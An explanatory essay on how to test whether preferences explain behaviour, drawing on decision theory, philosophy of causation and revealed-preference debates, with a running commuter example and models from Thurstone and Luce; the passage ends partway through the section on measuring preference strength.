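# Do preferences explain behaviour? How to test the claim across situations

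## What it means for preferences to explain behaviour

A preference explanation accounts for what a person, animal, firm or machine did by citing what it preferred, along with its beliefs, abilities and options. Economists use such explanations to model markets, psychologists test them in the laboratory, and most people give several a day. An ambitious version claims that preferences are proportionally responsible for behaviour and that which preference takes priority depends on the situation. Both claims appear in several fields in different wordings, so a test has to begin by establishing what they mean.

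A commuter either cycles to work or takes the bus each morning. Cycling saves her 10 minutes. She cycles on 80% of dry mornings and 20% of wet ones. This morning it rained and she took the bus. A colleague says she did so "because she prefers it". This explanation may add something to the record of her choices, or it may only restate it.

Saying only that someone preferred what they chose explains little. *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List, 2016) gives the example of somebody who chose teaching over banking and can only say that he preferred it. A better answer would name what he saw in the two careers, perhaps a contribution to society in one and money in the other, and how he ranks those things. Working out a ranking from the commuter's choices on past mornings and then showing that it fits them doesn't help either. The Paris School of Economics' summary of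 the same title calls this "postdicting".

The explanation becomes more informative once it predicts what she will do on mornings that nobody has recorded yet. If she takes the bus because she dislikes getting wet, good waterproofs should put her back on the bicycle, and a month of fog without rain should not change her habits. A held-out test checks such predictions against choices or situations that nobody used to fit the model. She might instead take the bus because the cycle path floods, or because she believes that her brakes fail in the wet.

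A prediction can be correct without showing why the person made the choice. Wolfgang Schwarz describes someone who prefers coffee to peppermint tea for the taste, where the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. A theorist who thought she chose by the colour of the cup would predict the same choice. Similarly, if the commuter's wet mornings are always her dark ones too, we can't tell from any number of records whether she dislikes rain or riding in the dark.

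### The basic terms

A preference is a system's ranking of one option or outcome above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats it as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to somebody and compares one thing with another, unlike the judgment that something is good. There is disagreement about whether the ranking is a mental state, a disposition to choose or a modeller's summary, but the definitions here do not depend on the answer. A stated preference is one that the system reports or shows in hypothetical choices. A revealed preference is one that an observer ascribes to the system based on its actual choices.

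A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. If only the order matters, any numbers that preserve it will work. Giving the bicycle 2 and the bus 1 represents the same preference as giving them 200 and 1.

Beliefs are separate from preferences. In *Evaluative Cognition*, Pollock describes a loop in which an agent forms beliefs that represent the world, evaluates the world as those beliefs represent it, makes plans and acts. The commuter's belief that it will rain is part of how she represents the world, while her dislike of rain is part of how she evaluates it. Capability is what she is able to bring about, regardless of her preferences, so a puncture reduces it without changing her tastes. The situation covers the circumstances of the choice other than her own lasting traits. Dietrich and List define context about as broadly. In their account,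 it fixes the available options and may also include a default, background music, the temperature of the room, or whether the chooser is sober or drunk.

The rational choice model puts ranking and options together. From the set K of options open to it, the system picks whatever it ranks at least as high as everything else in K:

C(K) = {x in K : x ≽ y for every y in K}

Here C(K) stands for what the agent chooses from the options K, and ≽ means "at least as good as". The model fails if, for example, the commuter takes the bicycle when the bus and a lift are also available, but takes the bus when only the bicycle and the bus are available. No ranking of the three produces both choices, because the first requires the bicycle to be at least as good as the bus and the second requires the bus to be strictly better. Dietrich and List see this as a point in favour of the hypothesis that choices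 rest on preferences, because it shows that the hypothesis is falsifiable, provided the modeller has first specified the options.

When an agent is uncertain what its actions will lead to, a ranking of outcomes is not enough to determine its choice. *Values*, an introductory page on agent foundations (the theory of what agents are and how they represent goals), gives the example of an agent that can go left, which changes nothing, or right, which leads to something good or something bad. Preferring good to neutral and neutral to bad does not determine which way to go. The agent also needs to weigh how good or bad each outcome is by how likely it is, usually by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding up the products.

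For the commuter, count utility in minutes. The bus is worth 0 and a dry ride 10. Suppose that a soaking is as bad for her as losing 20 minutes, so that a wet ride is worth −10. It is dry when she sets off, and the forecast gives a 30% chance of a downpour on the way. The expected utility of cycling is then

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4

which beats the 0 of the bus, so she cycles. With a 60% chance of rain the sum comes to −2 and she takes the bus. Her preferences are the same in both cases, and only her belief about the weather has moved. This is why an explanation that cites preferences without beliefs is incomplete. The calculation also asks more of the numbers than the ordinal scale did, because now the distances between them matter. Ramsey, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, worked out how to obtain such distances from preferences between gambles.

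Her actual record does not fit this model as it stands. If the mornings differed only in weather, a strict maximiser with a clear preference would cycle on every dry morning or on none, but she cycles on four in five. Either the mornings differ in ways the record omits (a heavy bag, a flat tyre), or her choices are partly random.

### Three readings of "proportionally responsible"

The word "proportionally" can mean a share, a strength or a level of detail, and evidence for one is not by itself evidence for the others.

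On the share reading, preferences account for part of the variation in behaviour, and abilities, beliefs, habits and chance account for the rest. For the commuter, the variation to explain is the 60-percentage-point drop in cycling from dry mornings to wet ones. If the path floods on some wet mornings, part of the drop occurs because she can't cycle then. Her dislike of getting wet can account for at most the rest of the drop.

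On the strength reading, a stronger preference shows more in behaviour. This calls for a random choice model, in which stronger preferences make a choice more probable instead of certain. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the version most common in machine learning, Boltzmann rationality. The probability of a choice c is proportional to an exponential of its expected utility:

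P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

When β is zero the system chooses at random, and as β grows it gets closer to always taking the best option. With the utilities assumed above and a β of about 0.14, the rule yields 80% cycling on dry mornings and 20% on wet ones. This match is not evidence for the rule, because it uses two adjustable numbers (β and the 20 minutes) to reproduce two percentages. The rule becomes testable when the time saved changes. On dry mornings it implies about 67% cycling if the bicycle saves 5 minutes and about 94% if it saves 20. If new bus lanes cut the saving to 5 minutes and she still cycles on 80% of dry mornings, that would be evidence against the strength reading, at least for her preference for speed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more generally that people depart from the best option systematically, for instance when rewording the options sways them, and that random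 slips do not reproduce such patterns.

The share of variation in behaviour that a preference explains depends on more than the preference's strength. In a year without rain, the commuter may hate getting wet as much as ever, but her dislike explains none of the variation in how she travels because nothing triggers it. A weak preference can explain most of the variation when everything else is equal and choices contain little noise.

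The level-of-detail reading comes from the philosophy of causation, where a "proportional" cause is neither too general nor too specific for its effect. *Proportionality* (2021), a post on James Woodward's book *Causation with a Human Face*, retells the standard example, which is Stephen Yablo's. A trainer has taught a pigeon named Sophie to peck at red targets and nothing else. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. The proportional cause is that the target is red. Citing its scarlet colour would be too specific, since she would have pecked at any other red, and citing the fact that it is coloured would be too general, since she would have ignored blue.

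Yablo turned the intuition into two tests, which the survey *Proportionality in Causation, Part I* sets out. Cause A screens off cause B from an effect if the effect would still have happened had A occurred without B. A cause is *enough* for the effect if it screens off every more specific version of itself, and *required* if no more general version screens it off. A proportional cause passes both tests.

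By this standard, "she dislikes getting wet" describes the commuter's preference at about the right level of detail. "She dislikes getting wet on Tuesdays" is too specific, because she would still have taken this morning's bus if she disliked getting wet but had no special feeling about Tuesdays. "She dislikes some discomfort or other" is too general, because if the only discomfort she disliked were hard seats, she would have cycled in the rain.

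Philosophers disagree over what goes wrong when a cause fails these tests. Christian List and Peter Menzies hold that the causal claim is then false. Woodward holds that it explains less well, and Thomas Bontly thinks it may be true but misleading to assert. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober object to the strictest view by pointing to functions that give the same output for different inputs. If inputs of 3 and 22 both produce 6, it seems wrong to deny that the 3 caused the 6 merely because 22 would have produced it too. Woodward responds by treating proportionality as a matter of degree. On this view, a causal claim is false if it asserts a dependence that does not exist, but merely less good than it could be if it leaves out one that does.

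The graded version is more useful for testing preferences because it lets a researcher compare two descriptions of the same preference by what each leaves out. Suppose drizzle and downpours are equally common on wet mornings, and the commuter cycles in 35% of the drizzle and 5% of the downpours. Her average on wet mornings is still 20%, but "she avoids rain" now leaves out information that "the harder it rains, the more she avoids it" includes. Yablo's tests are also hard to apply here because they depend on whether the effect *would* have followed, and her choices are only more or less likely. In *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, David Kinney and Tania Lombrozo discuss measures for such cases, which score a candidate cause by how much information interventions on it provide about the effect.

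### Three ways for priorities to shift

Most choices involve several preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes partial preferences, which concern one aspect of the options, from the total preference, which takes everything into account. One common approach gives each aspect a utility and a weight, then adds up the weighted utilities to get the total. This assumes that the aspects contribute independently, so getting soaked must be equally bad for the commuter whether or not she is also short of time. One preference has priority over another in a situation if it has the larger weight there, or if it prevails when the two conflict. Some philosophers doubt that weights exist before the choice. Robert Nozick thought that people assign weights to reasons in deciding, rather than discover them.

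If we observe the commuter putting speed first on dry days and comfort first on wet days, any of three things may have happened.

Perhaps only the options differ. Cycling saves her ten minutes on any morning, but on a wet one it also means a soaking. If avoiding a soaking is worth 20 minutes to her, the same weights imply that she should usually cycle in the dry and usually take the bus in the rain. Her choices on dry mornings cannot show whether she puts comfort or speed first, because the two don't conflict then.

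The weights themselves may differ. Suppose that on mornings when she has overslept, a minute counts three times as much to her. The wet ride is then worth 3 × 10 − 20 = 10, and she cycles through the rain. The road, the bus and the weather are the same, but a soaking now counts as much as just under 7 minutes instead of 20. *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (2026) describes an artificial agent in which a trained network reads the current state, sets the weights of competing objectives and passes them to the part that acts. In such a system the designers know that the weights change, because they built it that way. Even so, according to the paper, a readable list of weights does not by itself reveal the mechanism that causes the behaviour.

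Alternatively, a different preference may be active. One of Dietrich and List's invented dinner guests, Weak-willed William, politely leaves the last fruit of each kind in the basket and takes a small apple because there are two apples. When the basket also holds a chocolate-covered pear, the smell makes him forget about politeness altogether, and he reaches for the big banana. Similarly, the commuter might not think about the rain on a morning when her cycling club is waiting at the corner, because she wants to keep up with them, a wish that plays no part on other days. A forum post, *towards sub agent dynamics and conflict*, describes a similar competition between someone's wish to drink at a party and the wish to be productive, which takes over the next morning. *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, a post by DragonGod, generalises the idea and treats values as "contextual influences on decision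 making" rather than a single fixed utility function. DragonGod labels the argument low-confidence speculation and reports no experiment.

An inactive preference could be treated as one with a weight of zero, so the boundary between the last two cases is not sharp, but one would observe different behaviour in each. If the weight of staying dry has merely fallen, a downpour should deter the commuter more than drizzle does. If the preference is inactive, the amount of rain should make no difference.

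Changed weights are harder to distinguish from changed options, because a theorist can always redescribe one as the other. Being ten minutes late for work is a different outcome from being ten minutes less early, so perhaps the overslept commuter has her old preferences and faces new options. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that much of what looks like changing taste, including addiction and fashion, is compatible with stable preferences under changing prices and incomes. Dietrich and List concede that their own model can describe a chooser as having either fixed preferences over options she sees differently or changing preferences over the same options. But they require anyone who says that the chooser cares about different things in two situations to point to some feature in which the situations differ. Testers should therefore write down the options and the relevant features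 of the situations before looking at the choices. Otherwise they can explain away any shift in priorities by redescribing the options, and any failed prediction by assuming that priorities shifted.

### The steps of a test

Some recent work denies that people have the settled preferences that such a test would look for. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) rejects the assumption that preferences exist before action and stay much the same across contexts. It proposes layers that range from momentary pulls to lasting commitments and abstract values. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) goes further, arguing that preferences are produced by a process that completes patterns from memory, identity and social context, and are not a prior cause of behaviour. Its example is a listener who moves from rock to electronic music, which a model of stationary preferences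 cannot accommodate. This example counts only against preferences that never change, and the claim at issue allows them to change. The causal objection is more serious, because if one process produces both the commuter's dislike of rain and her bus rides, changing the dislike might not change how she travels. Records of her mornings cannot settle whether it would, so a test needs an intervention as well as measurements.

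The steps below run in order, since each relies on the ones before it.

1. Fix what "preference" refers to, and how to describe the options and situations. The claim is empty if the preference turns out to be nothing over and above the behaviour it should explain.
2. Measure the preferences and their strength. It counts against the claim if repeated measurements under the same conditions disagree, so that the commuter trades 20 minutes for a soaking on Monday and 2 on Thursday with nothing to account for the change.
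3. Check the choices against the rational choice model, allowing for some randomness. Reversals and cycles that go beyond what chance would produce count against a consistent ranking.
4. Separate preferences from beliefs, abilities and errors. If the commuter cycles just as often in the rain as in the dry once the flooded path has reopened, her dislike of rain explained nothing.
5. Change a preference, or use the measured one to predict behaviour of another kind, such as whether she buys waterproofs. The claim suffers if the behaviour stays where it was, or if the predictions do no better than a guess from her past averages.
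6. Hold the options constant and vary the situation. If one set of weights predicts held-out mornings in every situation as well as separate sets do, there is no sign that priorities shift, though the first half of the claim may survive. If the weights change with no pattern that carries over to new mornings, talk of shifting priorities fits anything and predicts nothing.
7. Estimate the share of the behaviour that preferences account for. A share near zero counts against the claim, and so does one that swings widely between equally reasonable methods of calculating it.

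## Deciding what the word "preference" refers to

When a colleague says that the commuter took the bus "because she prefers it", the word "prefers" could refer to a state of her mind, a tendency to choose the bus, or a summary of her past choices. Each meaning has defenders among economists and philosophers. Choosing between them is the first step in a test because the meaning determines what a preference can explain.

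Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, defends the mental reading. In his view, a preference is a total subjective comparative evaluation, where "total" means that it includes everything that influences the choice except beliefs and constraints. If the commuter feels guilty about bus fumes, the guilt is already part of her ranking and can't compete with it. The ranking need not be careful and may rest partly on a whim. Because the ranking is distinct from the bus ride, it can cause the ride, given her beliefs.

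On the dispositional reading, a person prefers the bus on wet mornings if she is disposed to take it when it rains. She can have this preference throughout a dry month, just as salt is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water. A disposition covers choices she would make as well as those she has made, so it supports predictions. This reading leaves open what in her produces the choices.

The summary reading grew out of a programme that the economist Paul Samuelson began in 1938. At the time, economists derived consumers' purchases from preferences that nobody could observe. Samuelson wanted to drop "the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and start from the purchases. As Guala (2019) recounts in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, he showed that the standard analysis of demand needs only a simple consistency condition on choices. The term "revealed preference" came ten years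 later, and some historians doubt that Samuelson himself meant to reduce preferences to behaviour. For those who did, a utility function that gives the bus 2 and the bicycle 1 is shorthand for the fact that she picks the bus. It can forecast her next choice if the pattern continues, but it does not explain why the pattern would continue.

*The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) separates several things now called "revealed preference theory": a set of tools for deriving utility functions from choices, a rule that economists should admit only choices as evidence, and the claim that preferences are nothing more than patterns of choice. A tester can use the tools without accepting that claim.

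### The circularity objection

If preferences are only patterns of choice, they seem unable to explain choices. The argument is short:

1. "She prefers the bus to the bicycle" means only that she chooses the bus over the bicycle.
2. So "she chose the bus because she prefers it" means that she chose the bus because she chose the bus.
3. No event causes itself.
4. Her preference is therefore not why she chose the bus.

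The game theorist Ken Binmore, who defends revealed preference, accepts the conclusion. He imagines a chooser named Pandora and uses the name "Causal Utility Fallacy" for the idea that she takes b rather than a because b has more utility for her. In a passage that Vredenburgh (2023) quotes in *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences*, he says that observers credit Pandora with a preference for b because she picks it, so the preference is a record of her choice. Binmore is content with this because he thinks the theory's purpose is to forecast. Hausman instead rejects step 1, because economists do explain choices by preferences and not all of their explanations are trivial.

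If Binmore is right about the meaning, the claim that preferences are responsible for some proportion of behaviour fails whatever the data show. Defining the preference as a summary of only the commuter's past bus rides doesn't solve the problem, because those rides, though separate events from today's, did not cause it unless they formed a habit.

### A reply from segregated neighbourhoods

Vredenburgh defends the view that preferences are dispositions and argues that they can still explain outcomes. She assumes a counterfactual theory of causation, on which the effect would have been different if the cause had been different. She therefore needs to find outcomes that would change if people's dispositions to choose changed. Her example is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation.

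Two groups of about equal size, dogs and cats, live on a grid with at most one animal per cell. Each animal has a tolerance threshold F between 0 and 1. It stays where it is if the share of its neighbours that are its own kind is at least F. Otherwise it moves to the nearest empty cell where the share is high enough. With a threshold of 0.4, a dog with five neighbours stays if at least two of them are dogs and otherwise moves. An animal's preference in this model consists only of the rule for moving, and the model includes nothing about what dogs think of cats.

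The animals end up in a random pattern when their thresholds are below one third and segregated when they are above it, even though a dog with a threshold of 0.4 is content to be outnumbered three to two. Lowering every animal's threshold from 0.4 to 0.3 would therefore change the pattern from segregated to random. The circularity objection doesn't apply here, because the pattern is distinct from any one animal's tendency to move.

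It is unclear whether anyone could carry out such a change. A school programme that encouraged warmer feelings towards the other group might lower some people's thresholds and raise others', and it would also change much else about them. Vredenburgh follows James Woodward in requiring only that the intervention be logically possible. We can say how the tides depend on the moon's position, for example, without being able to move the moon. Logical possibility is enough to give the causal claim a meaning, but testing the claim requires an intervention that somebody can perform or a chance event that makes the same change.

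Schelling's model also leaves out house prices, incomes and organised discrimination. Vredenburgh can accept these omissions because she needs to show only that dispositions *can* explain, and that they do where no other cause matters much. This leaves open how far they explain segregation in an actual city.

She goes on to argue that a disposition sometimes explains better than a state of mind, and gives three conditions under which this happens.

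Many different states of mind may each be able to produce the disposition. One resident leaves a neighbourhood out of hostility. Another likes living among different people provided that 40% are like her, and a third feels uneasy. If all three follow the same rule, they produce the same residential pattern, and an explanation that cites the rule covers them all. The link between rule and outcome must also hold when people's motives change. Vredenburgh finds this plausible in societies where group identity and ideology keep behaviour stable.

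The disposition may also be impossible to separate from its environment. In some models of financial markets, traders follow very simple rules and respond to prices that carry information no single trader has. Modellers then attribute the traders' behaviour to the interaction between trader and market.

Finally, the environment may constrain the system so strongly that its psychology hardly matters. Herbert Simon described an ant taking a winding path across a beach. Given that the ant is heading home, the pebbles and dunes account for nearly every turn.

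Strong constraint from the situation supports treating preferences as dispositions, but it weakens the claim that preferences explain much of the behaviour. If two ants with the same goal take different paths because one beach is smooth and the other rough, the beaches account for all of the difference between the paths, even though neither ant would have taken its path without the goal.

### One choice or many

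Vredenburgh thinks that part of the disagreement rests on an ambiguity in the word "choices". Her defence covers many people's choices in aggregate and the effects of those choices. She allows that a disposition may be a poor explanation of one person's choice of one option, because information about the person's reasons is often available, and reasons also help to predict what that person will do with options she has never faced.

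Saying that the commuter is disposed to take the bus in the rain implies that this morning's ride was no fluke and that without the disposition she would probably have cycled. The explanation therefore passes the counterfactual test, but only just, because it fits a dislike of getting wet, a distrust of her brakes and mere habit equally well. Guala recalls Molière's joke about the doctor who explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. A record of her taking the bus on twenty wet mornings would be better evidence that she has the disposition, but it would not show why she has it.

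Suppose that thousands of commuters switch to the bus when it starts to rain, and that the buses are overcrowded on wet days. The reply succeeds in this case because the crowding depends on the disposition to switch, whatever the passengers' motives. A transport planner who knew only about that disposition could explain the crowding and respond to it.

The mental reading has its own difficulty, because knowing a person's preferences may not be enough to explain a single choice. Grüne's thesis *Rational Causes* illustrates this, following Donald Davidson, with Hans, a young man who usually visits his grandmother because he wants to inherit her money. Once, to his own surprise, he went out of fondness. Today he is visiting again, with both motives. Either would make the visit reasonable, so showing that he has a motive and that it fits does not show that he acted on it. A tester who adopts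 the mental reading has to find out both which preferences Hans has and which one he acted on.

### Preferences and the mechanisms beneath them

A neuroscientist might object to both readings that the real cause of a choice is a brain process. One answer is that a cause should be proportional to its effect, neither too specific nor too general. In Yablo's example, a pigeon pecks at a scarlet target because it is red, since she would have pecked at a crimson one too. Preferences may likewise be the proportional causes of choices, when a person with the same preference would have made the same choice even if the underlying brain process had been slightly different.

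Suppose a resident with a threshold of 0.4 moves away, and her threshold comes from fear. If she had felt no fear but had the same threshold because she wanted neighbours who speak her language, she would still have moved, so in Yablo's terms the threshold screens off the fear. "She cares who her neighbours are" is too general to explain the move, because she might have cared only a little, had a threshold of 0.1 and stayed.

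The same reasoning applies to one person's behaviour over time. Guala describes Tony, who once fell ill after eating pepperoni pizza and has refused it three times since. The first time, he followed a gut feeling. The second time, he remembered the illness and decided against the pizza, and by the third he was avoiding it out of habit. "He prefers not to eat pepperoni" covers all three refusals, whereas the gut feeling explains only the first. Grüne spells out the metaphysics by distinguishing causal relevance from causal efficacy. A preference is causally relevant because its presence ensures that there is some lower-level state to produce the behaviour, even though the preference does not produce it directly. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit call this kind of account a program explanation.

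A main objection to proportionality is that it excludes genuine causes. If fear drove the resident from her home, it seems wrong to deny that fear caused the move just because another motive would also have led her to leave. Shapiro and Sober make this objection about inputs and outputs, and it is persuasive here. The screening-off test also assumes that her threshold would have stayed at 0.4 without the fear. In practice, removing the fear might lower the threshold, and anyone who wanted her to stay would have good reason to try to reduce her fear.

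Woodward's graded version of the condition avoids the worst of this problem because it allows both descriptions to be true. Which one is better depends on the effect being explained. If frightened residents leave within a week and the others take a year, the threshold explains why they move and the fear explains how soon. A tester therefore has to specify the behaviour to be explained before deciding whether a preference or a mechanism explains it better.

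### Neither behaviour nor mind

Guala rejects both the view that preferences are behaviour and the view that they must be mental. He argues against the behavioural view with an example of two diners who both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it best, while Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but believes it is closed. They make the same choice with opposite preferences, so a preference can't simply be a choice. An observer can't work out the beliefs from behaviour first either, because this requires knowing the preferences.

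In his own account, preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have many different causal bases. He writes the form of the explanation as

C [+ causal basis] → B

where C stands for the circumstances, including what the system believes, and B for the behaviour. The brackets mark what the explanation leaves out. A preference tells us that the system does B in C, and a further investigation has to find out how.

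Sometimes that investigation finds a cause that isn't psychological. A buyer who compares cars two at a time on comfort, speed and price, and takes whichever wins on two of the three, can end up preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. A hiring committee of three that votes on candidates in pairs can produce the same kind of cycle, even though each member ranks the candidates consistently. The buyer's cycle comes from a mental shortcut, and presenting the cars differently might break it. The committee's cycle comes from its voting procedure, so reframing the candidates won't help and the university would have to change the rules.

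Economists and biologists also apply choice theory to animals. Laboratory mice that have to work for different types of water follow a well-defined demand curve. Hermit crabs that receive electric shocks are more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one. In Guala's view, we can credit these animals with preferences because their behaviour shifts systematically with costs and benefits. Testers can use this responsiveness as a criterion. Preferences could not explain a cocaine habit that stayed exactly the same at any price, for example, though Guala notes that even addicts are rarely so unresponsive.

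Dietrich and List would describe much of this as mental, because they count a state as a preference if it plays the right role in producing action, whatever it is made of. Guala answers that such a broad use of "mental" would need a single science that explains the preferences of people, committees, crabs and robots, and he sees no prospect of one. He proposes the slogan "Sociology for committees, engineering for robots, and psychology for humans". Hausman has accepted the point about non-human choosers and now defines only human preferences as total comparative evaluations.

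### What economists need from the concept

Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that even people who want psychological explanations should treat the preferences in economic models as choices rather than mental states. For example, she drinks coffee on an ordinary morning and tea before an important meeting. No fixed strict ranking of "coffee" and "tea" yields both choices, so a model has to rank longer descriptions, such as "coffee, with no meeting today, when I am not running late and there is milk in the house". But on a sleepy morning she thinks of little except coffee, and she has no attitude to the long description. Her coarser attitudes, such as a liking for the taste and a wish to stay calm, explain her choice.

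Thoma thinks the model is still useful because patterns of choice show which features make a difference, and an observer can infer the coarser attitudes from those features. Adding that the ranking exists in the chooser's mind contributes nothing. If a child swaps one picture card for another and says "because I preferred it", we still don't know whether the new card completes a set or is just prettier. Leaving out the mechanism also keeps the theory general enough to cover choices made from habit, impulse, duty or calculation, and researchers have fitted the same models to rats and pigeons.

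Hausman replies that the long descriptions of options are an idealisation whether one thinks of preferences as choices or as evaluations. Someone who has recorded many of Thoma's mornings will still be surprised when a sore throat makes her choose tea on a quiet day. On either view, one refines the description as far as the problem requires. He also points out that a claim about what somebody *would* choose is a prediction, not a choice. The prediction rests on a disposition to choose given a certain belief, which in his view is already a mental preference.

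Thoma handles the case of Tony and the closed pizzeria by letting the list of options depend on what the chooser believes, so Vesuvio was never on Tony's list. Hausman objects that on this account the two diners have made different choices, and nobody could tell this by watching them. Beck asks which of a chooser's many beliefs about the options the modeller should include. Thoma proposes including only those that affect the choice. But a belief about caffeine affects the choice because the chooser cares about staying calm, so a modeller who selects beliefs this way is still using information about motives.

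Beck also considers how one would intervene on a preference if preferences were choices. Suppose someone picks coffee over tea, and later picks a coin toss for coffee over a coin toss for tea. A strict behaviourist who wants a causal explanation has to say that the first choice caused the second. An experimenter could test this by changing only the first choice, for instance by making her hand land on the tea. Whatever made her want coffee is still there, so she will presumably still bet on coffee. If the experimenter instead changes whatever produced the first choice, the second choice should change too. But that means intervening on something behind the choices, which the behaviourist declined to talk about.

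This seems to refute the view that preferences are individual choices. It is a weaker objection to the view that they are dispositions, because a change in the disposition could alter both choices at once. Beck then wonders how the dispositional view differs from the view that preferences are mental states defined by their role. Much of the disagreement between those two views looks like one about the word "mental".

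Beck partly agrees with the sceptics about single choices. If a preference already includes everything the chooser cares about, then "she chose it because she preferred it" is close to true by definition. Large sets of choices are different, because a utility function that has to fit all of them rules out many mechanisms. If an observer sees Thoma only on days without meetings, "she always ranks coffee above tea" summarises the record perfectly. But it is wrong as a claim about what produces her choices, because she will choose differently when she has an important meeting.

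Hausman adds an example in which the chooser has a preference about something she cannot choose. A citizen votes for P over Q because of who she wants to win, but she cannot decide the winner by herself. Her vote helps to predict how she will choose between R and S only if it shows which policies or personalities she favours. Past choices are evidence of what she favours, and the prediction is based on that. Grüne argues similarly that if preferences concern only fully specified outcomes, they explain only exact repetitions of earlier choices.

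### Tests for each meaning

If "preference" means a summary of choices, a tester can check whether the commuter's choices are consistent and whether a utility function fitted to her spring choices predicts her summer ones. Success would show that her behaviour is orderly, but it could not show that preferences cause any of it. This reading is therefore no use for testing whether preferences explain behaviour, though its methods are useful for that.

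If the word means a disposition, the tester should vary the circumstances and the costs. The commuter should respond in a regular way when the fare goes up or the rain gets heavier, including at fares and in weather not yet recorded. The tester also has to know what she believes, because a false report of a bus strike would make her cycle without changing what she prefers. The test doesn't require asking her how she feels, so this is the natural reading for firms, crabs and committees. To explain a larger outcome such as crowded buses, the tester would compare towns whose residents differ in the disposition but have similar weather, fares and timetables.

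On the mental reading, we need evidence of the preference other than the choice it is meant to explain. In a case that Beck takes from Guala, neither Tony nor Vince gives money for the neighbourhood's Christmas fair. Tony expects nobody else to give and regrets that the fair won't happen, while Vince hates Christmas fairs. Tony's regret is a reason to predict that he would contribute if his neighbours did, even if this has never happened. We also need to change one motive at a time, keeping the options and the chooser's other beliefs as steady as possible. For example, Hans's grandmother could tell him that she has left all her money to somebody else and that the will is final. If he believes her and keeps visiting as often as before, he was not visiting for the inheritance.

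## Measuring preferences and their strength

Economists once took the strength of a preference to be a quantity of pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vilfredo Pareto objected in 1909 that nobody could measure that quantity accurately, so social scientists should settle for ranking options. A ranking is enough to predict someone's choices only if they never waver, and testing whether stronger preferences show more in behaviour requires some measure of strength. Researchers mostly rely on how often a system chooses an option and what it gives up to get that option.

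### Asking, ranking, choosing and paying

The easiest way to find out what the commuter prefers is to ask her. She can rate her dislike of rain from 1 to 10, and can also rate things she has never been offered, such as a covered cycle path. But she may report less dislike of rain to an employer who has just paid for a bicycle shed than to a friend. Her 8 may also reflect a stronger or weaker dislike than a colleague's 8.

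Asking her to rank the bicycle, the bus, a lift and walking avoids the numbers but loses the strength of her preferences, because the order is the same whether she prefers the bicycle to the bus slightly or strongly. A ranking can also contain preferences that she doesn't have. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that a person who knows which of five objects she wants has no need to rank the other four. Some pairs may not be comparable at all, such as the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. If a form requires a complete ranking, she will give one anyway, and the lower half may be guesswork.

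Hypothetical pairs are easier to answer, and they let a researcher vary one feature at a time, for example by asking whether someone would choose a wet bike ride that saves 15 minutes or the bus. But people tend to overstate what they would pay when nothing depends on the answer. In 2001, John List and Craig Gallet reviewed experiments on hypothetical and real payments and found that people overstated the amount by a factor of about three on average. The order of the two options can also affect the answer.

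An experimenter can reduce exaggeration by making people act on their answers. In a common design, the experimenter asks participants to choose between many pairs of options, then carries out one of their choices, picked at random. A commuter who would rather take the bus but says she would cycle may then have to cycle in the rain. This method only works for options the experimenter can supply. Participants may also choose whatever ends the session soonest, in which case their choices reveal a wish to finish rather than the preference under study.

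The amount of time or money someone will give up for an option shows how much they want it. If the commuter gives up 15 minutes to avoid a soaking but refuses to give up 25, staying dry is worth between 15 and 25 minutes to them. This puts very different kinds of preferences on one scale. But the scale depends on what a minute or a pound is worth to each person. A rich commuter may spend more on taxis than a poor one who hates rain just as much, and someone with no money can't pay anything, whatever they prefer.

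### From frequencies to strengths

Whichever method a researcher uses, the answers will vary from one occasion to the next, and this variation is evidence of how strong a preference is. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a row of coffee cups, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker who takes her coffee unsweetened can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but she clearly prefers the first cup to the thousandth. If we assume she values two cups equally whenever she can't taste a difference between them, we have to conclude that she values the first and the thousandth equally.

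A model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927 avoids this conclusion. Each time the chooser considers option i, it has a momentary value uᵢ + Xᵢ, where uᵢ is fixed and Xᵢ is random noise. She takes the option whose momentary value is higher. In the simplest version, Case V, the noise is normal with the same spread σ for every option. If it is also independent from option to option, then

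P(i over j) = Φ( (uᵢ − uⱼ) / σ√2 )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. One grain of sugar moves the probability so slightly away from 50% that a dozen tastings won't reveal it. Across a thousand cups the small differences add up to near certainty.

R. Duncan Luce took another route in 1959. He made no assumptions about noise and started with a condition on the choices themselves, that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. He proved that, if no option has a probability of zero or one, this condition holds exactly when each option has a strength v such that

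P(i from S) = vᵢ / (sum of vⱼ over every j in S)

If the bicycle has strength 4 and the bus 1, the commuter cycles on 4/5 of mornings. Strengths of 8 and 2 would do equally well, since only the ratio matters. For two options the rule reduces to vᵢ / (vᵢ + vⱼ), which is the Bradley-Terry model. Writing each strength as an exponential, v = eᵘ, turns it into the logit form:

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(uᵢ − uⱼ))

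This is the Boltzmann rule for two options, with β absorbed into the utilities.

Luce's rule is closely related to Thurstone's noisy comparison, though the two look quite different. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, explains that Thurstone's model produces Luce's rule if the noise is "double exponential" instead of normal. The double exponential is a lopsided curve that statisticians use for the largest of many random draws.

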